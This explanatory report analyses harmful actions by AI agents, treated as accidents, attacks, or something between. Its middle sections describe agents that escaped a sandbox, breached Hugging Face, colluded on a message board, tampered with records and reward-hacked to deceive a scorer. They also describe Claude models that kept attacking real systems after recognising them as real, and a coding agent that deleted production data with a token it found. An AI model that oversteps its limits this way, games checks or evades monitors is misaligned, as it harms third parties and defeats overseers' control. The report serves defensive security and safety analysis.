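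These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice the result of one attempt can raise or lower the next one's chance of success.

Suppose the check always stops nine out of ten kinds of harmful action and never stops the tenth. Someone who picks one kind at random and repeats it 20 times has a 10 per cent chance of success. An agent that tries six different kinds has a 60 per cent chance, and an attacker who tries all ten is certain to succeed.

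Attempts can also become more likely to succeed because a refusal often contains a clue. If the chance of getting through rises from 10 per cent on the first try to 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent on the next four, the chance of succeeding within five tries is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.85

That is almost as good as 20 tries without learning anything.

Even a much better check can fail against a large group of agents. Suppose it stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, and 1,000 agents each try once. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The company should expect about one success if the agents can't communicate, but it could face as many as 1,000 if the first successful agent can tell the others how it did it.

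It also matters whether the checks fail independently. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their failures are unrelated. If the same flaw causes all the misses in both, they will still miss 10 per cent.

### Sorting the defences

In its filing to NIST, Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the *harness*, and the environment. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to the tools, and keeps a record. The environment sets the outer limits on the files and networks the agent can reach.

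Anthropic argues that most security testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does. A bad decision that might do no harm in a sealed sandbox could be disastrous if the model has broad access to files and stored passwords. Anthropic makes this argument about prompt injection, but it applies equally to a model that has misread its instructions.

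Eight common defences compare roughly as follows.

| Defence | Main layer | Against accidents | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Tools | Strong | Strong |
| Isolation | Environment | Strong | Strong |
| Undo | The service the agent acts on | Strong for lost data | Useful if the attacker can't reach the backups |
| Clarifying questions | Model | Useful | Weak |
| Confirmation of risky actions | Harness | Useful | Partial |
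| Repeated testing | All four | Useful | Weak |
| Authentication | Tools | Usually weak | Strong |
| Injection filters | Model and harness | None | Partial |

Least privilege, isolation and undo help whether or not anyone is attacking, because they limit the damage whatever caused the failure. Companies seem to agree on their value. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that least privilege, isolation and controls on running agents formed the most commonly recommended combination in the filings to NIST. Filers also repeatedly asked for monitoring with a way to roll back what an agent had done.

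All three have limits. Undo can restore a deleted database, but it can't make a disclosed salary secret again. Narrow permissions work better for an agent with one job, such as paying a fixed list of suppliers, than for a general assistant whose owner wants it to handle anything. Anthropic notes that a general assistant needs broader access by design, so it depends more on other layers of defence.

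Clarifying questions mainly prevent accidents. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks on 16.4 per cent of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest tasks. As tasks get harder, its questions also increase faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

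The figure counts questions and doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. The danger is that an agent won't ask, as when the PocketOS agent guessed that a volume belonged only to staging. Questions help even less once an attacker has hijacked an agent, because an agent that mistakes planted instructions for genuine ones may see no reason to ask.

Confirmation lets a person decide whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic gives dropping a production database as an example of an action that may deserve a pause, even if the user's instruction could be read as permitting it. The weakness of confirmation is what Anthropic calls "consent fatigue", in which people get used to clicking "approve". If a user receives 200 requests a day and reads one in ten properly, they have about a 10 per cent chance of properly reading a single dangerous one. An agent that asked only before its three irreversible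 actions would probably get a proper answer each time. Anthropic also recommends showing people a short plan before work starts, when their attention is most useful.

Confirmation also gives some protection against attacks, since a person may notice that the agent is about to do something nobody requested. But an attacker can try to make the confirmation request look routine, whereas nobody deliberately disguises an accident. Repeated testing has a similar weakness, because it can show how often an agent fails in the conditions testers chose, but an attacker looks for others.

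Authentication and injection filters mainly defend against attacks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, which didn't help Crane because the agent's token was genuine. An injection filter looks for planted instructions, and an honest mistake doesn't involve any.

The label could most change a company's decision about defences built into the model. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, filers cited *adaptive* attacks (ones that adjust to the defence they meet) that got past defences against prompt injection and similar tricks more than 90 per cent of the time. The filers therefore would not count "the model will refuse" as a control. That is sensible advice about attackers, but a model's refusals may still prevent most accidents, and they are the kind of simple protection that Qi and colleagues feared a security-minded organisation would neglect.

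### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

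OpenAI reports that the agents got out, reached the public internet from 8 July, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His company first treated the intrusion as a crime and, once it knew the source, as something closer to an accident, although the damage was the same.

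The best evidence about the agents' aims is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

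The agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They were mostly not after answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating.

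METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for around 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about. As METR understands it, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

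The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. A third continued the attack but chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

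Agents also tampered with the records of their own work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained altered entries, all apparently small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of them trying to hide from people.

That last finding needs some caution. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The two checks share a flaw, since a model that tends to excuse certain behaviour may also fail to report it.

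OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible exercises, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. It also blames *reward hacking*, a form of specification gaming in which a model finds an unintended way to earn its training reward. OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat it.

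Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An average accident rate across all the exercises would have hidden how much of the risk came from this minority.

The message board also undermined the assumption that each agent's attempts were separate. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and after a second agent reproduced it, hundreds of agents switched to that attack. OpenAI concludes that a company needs several independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

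One of the agents accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. Signatures are a tool against impostors, but they also turned out to be useful against an honest mistake, just as the keyed tag lets Bob detect noise as well as Eve.

### Anthropic's three organisations

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

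That is about one run in 23,500, but four of the six runs came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Anyone who ran that exercise again risked causing the same accident.

All six runs were hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a flag. Anthropic's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

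The three models involved behaved differently when they encountered real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

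An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic finds it encouraging that this was the newest of the three models. But the models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also said the incidents differed from OpenAI's, because Claude had used an open connection while OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out.

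Later events make that explanation less convincing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

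In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident from the same partner's exercises. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says this assessment contradicts the July explanation, and reports that the company found bias in the reasoning. If a model tends to settle on whatever belief lets it finish its task, correcting the network settings won't be enough. noze also describes a monitor that accepted the model's own reasoning, another case of a check failing along with what it was checking. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

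### Fault, adversary or something between

One reason to call such an agent a fault is that people gave it its goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion piece, argues that both companies' models pursued their assigned objectives in environments that failed to contain them. On this view, as on Montel's, the remedy is tighter limits on what agents can access and do.

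OpenAI's follow-up tests give this view some support. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Rewriting the instructions would not reduce the danger from a hostile outsider by that much.

But clearer instructions can't be the whole answer. METR found that the ExploitGym instructions already limited agents to the specified weakness, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule. Calling this behaviour a fault also makes it easy to underestimate. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. This was one of the warning signs reported in Axios'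 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same activity from an unknown intruder would probably have caused more alarm.

That is a good reason to treat the agent as an adversary. The OpenAI agents looked for gaps, combined what they found, tried to evade automated security checks and changed their approach when something blocked them, which random faults don't do. The agents' motives made no practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to find the intruders, replace credentials and close the gaps just as it would have after a criminal attack.

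The word "adversary" is too strong if it implies that the agents wanted to hurt someone. METR found agents that were trying to pass a test and, often, to help one another. The word also understates how much control the developer has over the agents. Besides keeping them out, as it would a stranger, OpenAI can repair an impossible exercise, change what its training rewards or stop a run.

A company can also read its agents' written reasoning, which it can't do with a human attacker. OpenAI says its models were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

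Such an agent is therefore best described as something between a fault and an adversary. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The agent searches for a way past restrictions as an attacker would, but for a goal that people set and can change. A company should build the outer limits of the agent's environment as if an attacker were inside, because a persistent agent may find even a single gap. The company can reduce how often the agent tests those limits by using methods for preventing accidents, such as removing impossible tasks, letting the agent report that it is stuck and halting it after repeated refusals.

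The OpenAI agents behaved more like adversaries, since they broke through an existing barrier. Most of the Anthropic runs look more like faults, although Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. The PocketOS agent is harder to classify because it got around one obstacle by finding a token, then met no others. Nobody knows whether a confirmation request would have stopped it or led it to look for another route.

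## What a threat model misses when it assumes an attacker

Companies usually review what could go wrong before choosing their defences, and a review that starts from attackers can produce a different list of risks from one that starts from losses, even for the same system. PocketOS is a good case for comparing the two because much of its setup is public. Neither PocketOS nor Railway has published a review from before the deletion, so any analysis done now has the benefit of hindsight.

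### STRIDE and the thief

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is an acronym for six kinds of attack. An analyst draws a diagram of the system, marks the points where commands or data pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and considers all six kinds of attack at each point. For PocketOS, the diagram would include the developer's computer, the coding agent, the file with the token, Railway's API and the storage volume.

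- *Spoofing* means posing as someone else. Anyone who stole the token could pose as Crane.
- *Tampering* means changing data or code without permission. A thief could use the token to alter PocketOS's settings, or an outsider could plant instructions in something the agent reads.
- *Repudiation* means doing something and being able to deny it. A log that records only the token can't show whether Crane, a thief or an agent sent a command.
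- *Information disclosure* means leaking data. Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace, so a thief could have searched them all.
- *Denial of service* means making a system unusable. A single command could delete the production volume.
- *Elevation of privilege* means gaining powers that nobody granted. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete databases.

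The last two nearly describe what happened. A competent STRIDE review would probably have flagged the token, the missing confirmation step and the backups on the same volume. If the two companies had fixed these flaws to keep thieves out, the agent couldn't have done the damage either. So a review that assumes an attacker is still useful against accidents.

But an analyst using STRIDE wouldn't normally ask whether the agent itself might use the token in good faith, because the diagram shows the agent as one of the company's own tools. The analyst would ask whether an outsider could hijack the agent, and might well move on after hearing that it worked only on the company's own code.

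A reviewer who considers only attackers might make fixing the token a low priority, because a thief would first have to break into the developer's computer. But the agent was already working on that computer and reading its files.

The threat model also affects which fix the company chooses. Encrypting the computer's disk protects the token from someone who steals the machine, but not from the agent, which runs while the disk is unlocked. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message. Typing the name may stop a distracted person, but an agent can do it too, so approval on a phone that the agent can't reach is much better.

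STRIDE also has no category for an honest mistake about what a command will affect. The agent apparently thought the volume belonged only to staging, and nobody had to deceive it.

An experienced analyst could avoid some of this by treating the agent as an insider who might do anything its access allows. The term "elevation of privilege" doesn't strictly imply malice. The gap is partly due to habit, because people working through a list of attacks tend to imagine attackers.

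Anthropic's email example is harder to fit into the six categories. The agent had permission to delete emails, and its user had told it to delete some. Nobody posed as anyone else or gained new permissions, so an analyst could go through all six without finding the problem.

### STPA and the mistaken agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that many accidents happen even though every component works as designed, because people and machines control one another badly. Railway's side of the PocketOS case fits this description well, since its API worked as designed.

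The analyst begins with the losses the company wants to avoid. PocketOS might want to avoid leaving rental firms unable to serve their customers or losing booking records for good. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the production data are gone and nobody can reach a recent copy.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Crane's staff instruct the agent, the agent sends commands to Railway's API, and the API changes the volume. Error messages, status reports and the dashboard carry information back.

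For each command, the analyst asks whether it could create a hazard in any of these circumstances:

1. Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
2. Someone gives it when they shouldn't.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

None of the four questions depends on a motive. For the command "delete this volume", the obvious answer to the second question is that deletion is dangerous whenever the production system is using the volume. The third question brings up the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard had and its API lacked, and shows that deletion is also dangerous before someone has checked that a recent copy exists elsewhere.

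The first question is of little use here, because not deleting a volume only costs money. It is much more useful for the command "copy the data somewhere else", where it reveals the three-month gap in the backups Crane could reach.

The fourth question suits activities that last some time, such as the agent's attempt to repair its login. The safe moment to stop was when it found that its credentials didn't work. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

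In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons someone might give a dangerous command. One reason is that whoever controls the system may be wrong about its current state. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in Railway's API prompted the agent to check whether production was using it. An obvious fix is for the API to reply with the name of the environment and wait for confirmation. This might have corrected an agent that was confused about staging, but it would only confirm to an attacker that he had found the right target.

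An analyst would examine the people's beliefs in the same way. Crane thought the token could only manage domains. If he was also relying on the volume's backups to survive its deletion, that belief contradicted Railway's documentation, which, according to Crane, states that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A sentence in the documentation is a weak safeguard, since nobody has to read it before creating a backup.

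The same step applies to the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off site for every customer, but the agent's command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. An analyst who asked what people would see after a deletion might have found this fault beforehand, though Railway hasn't said that the misleading display caused Crane's long wait for an answer. An analyst using STRIDE would be more likely to end the analysis at the point where the attack succeeds.

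Railway's tests may have had a related gap. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded to the deletion by writing that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals, or tests, for this. Railway does test its own agent, which has to submit destructive changes for a user's review. If Cooper meant those tests, they couldn't have helped, because Crane's agent bypassed Railway's agent and sent its command straight to an older part of the API. An analyst who starts with the command "delete this volume" has to list every route by which it can arrive, and would have a good chance of noticing that one route lacked the usual delay.

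### Where each method fails

Companies that adopt STPA still have reason to use STRIDE, because an STPA diagram usually shows the lines of control that people intended. Nobody at PocketOS had intended the coding agent to control Railway's storage, so an analyst working before the deletion might have drawn no line between them. None of the four questions would then have applied. An analyst using STRIDE might have found the agent's route to the storage more easily, because attackers look for routes that nobody intended. STPA can reveal how the agent might misuse its access only after somebody has worked out what it can reach.

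STPA can also take a lot of work. If 50 commands matter to a company and each can apply to three environments, the four questions require 50 × 3 × 4 = 600 answers. Starting from losses reduces the work because the analyst can drop commands that couldn't cause a loss. But an agent with access to a command line can combine commands in ways that no list will fully cover.

A determined attacker is the hardest problem for this kind of analysis. An analyst may consider what happens if a warning fails to arrive, but an attacker can suppress every warning at once, at the worst possible moment. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. If an agent mistakenly deletes the production volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, rental firms will complain on Saturday morning and Crane can undo it. A thief could instead delete a volume of old records at the same hour. Nobody opens those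 records at weekends, so the delay would expire at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff returned.

The analysis also depends on which losses the analyst lists. If the list has only lost records and interrupted service, the analysis can miss a thief who copies every booking, because copying causes neither. Leveson and others have extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, so an analyst can include attackers but must choose to do so.

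The main findings for PocketOS compare as follows.

| Weakness | With STRIDE | With STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A domain token can delete volumes | Likely to appear | Appears if the analyst includes the agent's route to Railway |
| The agent uses the token in good faith | Usually missed | Likely to appear, once that route is on the diagram |
| The agent confuses production with staging | Usually missed | Likely to appear |
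| Deletion is immediate and takes the backups with it | Likely to appear | Likely to appear |
| Surviving backups look unavailable | Usually missed | Likely to appear |
| A thief quietly copies the bookings | Likely to appear | Missed if disclosure isn't a listed loss |
| An attacker hides a deletion until the delay expires | May appear | Often missed |

A small company probably won't do both in full. A compromise that takes less work is to list everything an agent can reach, as a security reviewer would for an attacker, and then ask what would happen if the agent used each item while trying to help.

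### Does NIST's guidance have the same gap?

Anthropic makes a similar criticism of NIST in its March 2026 filing. It claims that NIST's frameworks for securing AI cover outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one, but have no category for an uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. Anthropic attributes this gap to an assumption the documents share rather than to any single document.

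NIST's guidance is voluntary, but its omissions can still matter. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to influence government purchasing and insurance. A company might then be able to show that it followed the standard without having considered what its agents could do by mistake.

Four documents are relevant to the claim, apart from NIST's guidance on incidents, which Anthropic also criticises. The clearest support comes from AI 100-2, NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as it is titled, acknowledges that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", but excludes them. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities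 and knowledge. Someone classifying the PocketOS deletion would have to leave the last three blank because there was no attacker. The catalogue includes "misaligned outputs", but only as a type of attack. Its section on the security of agents is less than a page long.

The second document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025), is explicitly about misuse, and a footnote excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital-rights group, pointed out in its comments that the draft doesn't describe how to reduce accidental harm, but accepted that no single document could cover every risk.

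NIST's draft guidelines deal only with deliberate misuse, which seems somewhat inconsistent with their definition of the models they cover. NIST took that definition from a presidential order, which gives three examples of dangerous abilities. Two of them, helping people make weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks, normally involve someone who means harm. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, which a model might conceivably do without a malicious user.

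In one respect, guidance on accidents might be easier to write than guidance on misuse. NIST lists the difficulty of imitating real attackers as a major obstacle to measuring misuse, because a tester may lack an attacker's time, money or expertise. A company that wants to find accidents can give its agents ordinary work in a sealed copy of its systems and see what goes wrong.

The April 2024 draft of AI 600-1, NIST's profile of the risks of generative AI, had a category called "Human-AI Configuration", about how people and AI systems work together. It included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems (JD Supra, *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked NIST to make misalignment a separate category (MIRI, 2024).

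According to Anthropic, NIST dropped all the language on misalignment from the final version of July 2024. As *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026) quotes it, the final definition covers only problems such as automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), overreliance and emotional entanglement.

The change may have had a sensible reason, since a model that pursues the wrong goal doesn't fit well in a category about people's relationships with AI. MIRI's request suggests that it also thought misalignment fit poorly there. But this is a much stronger reason to move the wording elsewhere than to remove it.

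The final wording also weakens Anthropic's broader claim, because overreliance and emotional entanglement require neither an attacker nor a malicious user. A man who trusts a chatbot's bad advice about his chest pain fits the category quite well, as does a lonely user who becomes attached to a chatbot. NIST's profile therefore covered some benign-intent harm, mostly the kind that happens in conversation, but it dropped the wording that came closest to describing an agent with the wrong goal.

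The fourth document, SP 800-218A, covers secure development. Anthropic quotes its statement that practices for "the deployment and operation of AI systems" are out of scope. That exclusion matters because NIST staff have pointed people to this document for help with accidents. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides for a software supply chain conference, Vassilev (2025) divides AI risk into "adversarial" and "inherent". He puts errors, hallucinations and implementation flaws under inherent risk and says other standards address them, but names only SP 800-218A.

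Crane's trouble arose almost entirely in operation, and guidance limited to developing an AI model wouldn't have told him to look for the token.

### A reasonable scope for each document

Anthropic's description of the four documents is therefore mostly accurate. NIST's choice of scope is still defensible, because a catalogue of attacks would be harder to use if it included every way software can fail. Anthropic also calls each of the decisions about scope reasonable.

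NIST can also reply that accidents belong in its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from January 2023. Vassilev reproduces the framework's seven attributes of trustworthy AI, which list "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately. AI 800-1 refers readers to the framework for risks that it doesn't cover itself. On this view, NIST accounted for accidents under safety and reliability, and wrote its security documents about attacks. Anthropic also overstates its case when it describes the gap as a pattern across all of NIST's work, since the agency's 2012 guide to risk assessment explicitly counts honest mistakes as threats.

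The reply is correct but incomplete. The framework does call for someone to be responsible for safety and reliability, but a list of attributes won't prompt anyone to ask whether an agent might use an access token it happens to find because it is trying to be helpful. NIST wrote AI 600-1 to apply the general framework to generative AI, so that document was a natural place to raise the question, but the wording on misaligned goals disappeared from it.

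NIST had also begun to address the gap before Anthropic complained, by mentioning uncompromised models in its January request for comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that the request pointed respondents to existing guidance, including all four of these documents, and asked whether that guidance needed additions for agents. An additional profile for agents would fit what most respondents wanted, and could include STPA-style questions without changing the catalogue of attacks.

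Anthropic has a commercial interest in how NIST fills the gap, because it sells AI agents. About six weeks after the filing, an agent running on one of its models deleted PocketOS's data. Anthropic describes the new category in terms that rather favor vendors. It calls it "a failure where nothing malfunctioned" and says the examples aren't bugs in the conventional sense. A customer who lost 510 emails they wanted to keep might reasonably call it a bug and ask for compensation. Anthropic also wants NIST to provide shared terms and ways of measuring such failures, and warns against rules prescribing how companies design their agents.

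Still, a company that only wanted to protect its sales probably wouldn't ask a government agency to measure how often its products do the wrong thing. Anyone can also confirm the omissions by reading the documents, whatever Anthropic's motives for pointing them out.

### What happened when Britain changed the name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The same body carried on under the new name, so comparing its work before and after the change is a rough test of whether the security label draws attention away from accidents.

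In the opinion column *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025) writes that the government narrowed the institute's focus to threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and removed bias and other social harms from its scope. The change immediately started an argument about whether a security institute would ignore much of the harm that AI can do.

Leal has spent years running automated attacks on AI systems, so he has no obvious reason to be hostile to security work. But he warns that when organisations call something "security-only", they tend to define, staff and measure it as security and focus on preventing breaches. He says they could then neglect problems such as biased treatment, deceptive persuasion and misaligned agents. He thinks the opposite mistake is just as real, and that a company that talks only about safety may produce impressive documents but a chatbot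 that fails against the first competent attacker.

The institute's later work supports only part of that worry. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. Its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions online concerned a model that nobody had hijacked. Both are about harm that needs no attacker, so the institute hasn't confined itself to criminals and hostile states under its new name.

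Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. Neither the employer nor the developer wanted this, and no outsider interfered. This is benign-intent harm, and it falls within what Leal says the government removed from the institute's scope. The institute still seems to cover unintended harm only when it resembles a security threat, such as when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer by mistake.

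The US case is another reason not to infer too much from an organization's name. The US AI Safety Institute drafted AI 800-1 and left accidents out of it. CAISI, which replaced the institute in 2025, has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, yet it asked how uncompromised models might do harm.

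## Which harms count as incidents and get reported

Estimating how often agents cause accidents requires records of past accidents, and staff usually record an accident only if it fits their definition of an incident. A definition may require a certain kind of damage, a minimum amount of damage, a certain kind of AI system or a broken rule. The PocketOS deletion counts as an incident under some definitions but not others.

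NIST's guide to handling security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses three terms. An *event* is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An *adverse event* is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so it could be a power failure or an attack. A *cybersecurity incident* is a narrower category, and staff may have to analyse an adverse event before they know whether it is one. The PocketOS deletion was clearly an adverse event, but whether it was also a cybersecurity incident depends on a definition that Congress passed in 2014.

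### "Without lawful authority"

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two clauses, called here the jeopardy clause and the policy clause. The jeopardy clause covers an occurrence that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of an information system "without lawful authority". The policy clause covers an occurrence that violates, or is about to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

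Congress wrote the definition for federal agencies, and a federal purchasing rule, also titled *Definitions*, repeats both clauses. Private companies such as PocketOS can follow NIST's guide voluntarily.

In its March filing, Anthropic argues that the definition doesn't fit an uncompromised agent, because a properly deployed agent acting against its operator's wishes is "arguably operating with lawful authority". In the calendar example, the agent used access that the user had granted. Anthropic adds that the harm often lies in what the agent does in the world, which confidentiality, integrity and availability weren't designed to describe. Microsoft reached the same conclusion in its own filing, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

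The argument about authority depends on treating authority as access. But in the jeopardy clause, "without lawful authority" describes the act of putting data at risk, so it is at least as natural to ask whether anyone authorised that act. A cleaner who has a key to an office isn't thereby authorised to shred the files. On this reading PocketOS fits the clause, since nobody had authorised the agent to delete production data or use the domain token. The statute also defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and destruction can be improper without being malicious.

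The email example suits Anthropic better, because the user did order a deletion.

The policy clause is a bigger problem for Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic doesn't address it when discussing the definition. The clause doesn't mention authority, require damage, or specify who must commit the violation, so an agency could apply it to an AI agent without deciding whether a program can be guilty. If an employer's policy allows agents to send messages only through approved systems, the calendar agent violated that policy even though no data was harmed.

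Anthropic's three examples and the PocketOS case seem to come out as follows.

| Case | Jeopardy clause | Policy clause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes 530 emails instead of 20 | Arguable, because the user ordered a deletion | Probably not met |
| Agent sends a message through a calendar invitation | Probably not met | Met if a policy bars the agent from sending messages that way |
| Agent works out salaries from permitted documents | Arguable, because the employer had restricted access to salaries | Met if a policy covers salary information and not only the personnel system |
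| PocketOS deletion | Probably met | Depends on the company's written rules |

Under the policy clause, an agency could lower its incident count by having fewer rules. Suppose that AI agents at two agencies use a token they found in a file, and are stopped before they do any damage. If only one agency has a rule that staff and software may use a credential only for its stated purpose, that agency has an incident, while the other may have nothing to report.

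Anthropic's claim is too strong as a reading of the law, but it is a fair criticism of how people are likely to use the guide. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of incidents, including ransomware and phishing, and all seven involve an attacker. An employee who compared the PocketOS deletion with that list might well decide that it was not an incident. NIST could fix much of this problem by adding an eighth example, in which an agent destroys data by mistake.

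Anthropic also wants shared terms for such failures, but it concedes that no definition can settle every case in advance. Whether an action was a failure often depends on what the user wanted and what happened next.

### California's critical safety incidents

California set a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of incident:

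- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

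A catastrophic risk means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

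The PocketOS incident meets none of these tests. Nobody stole a model's weights, nobody was hurt, no account describes the agent deceiving Anthropic, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

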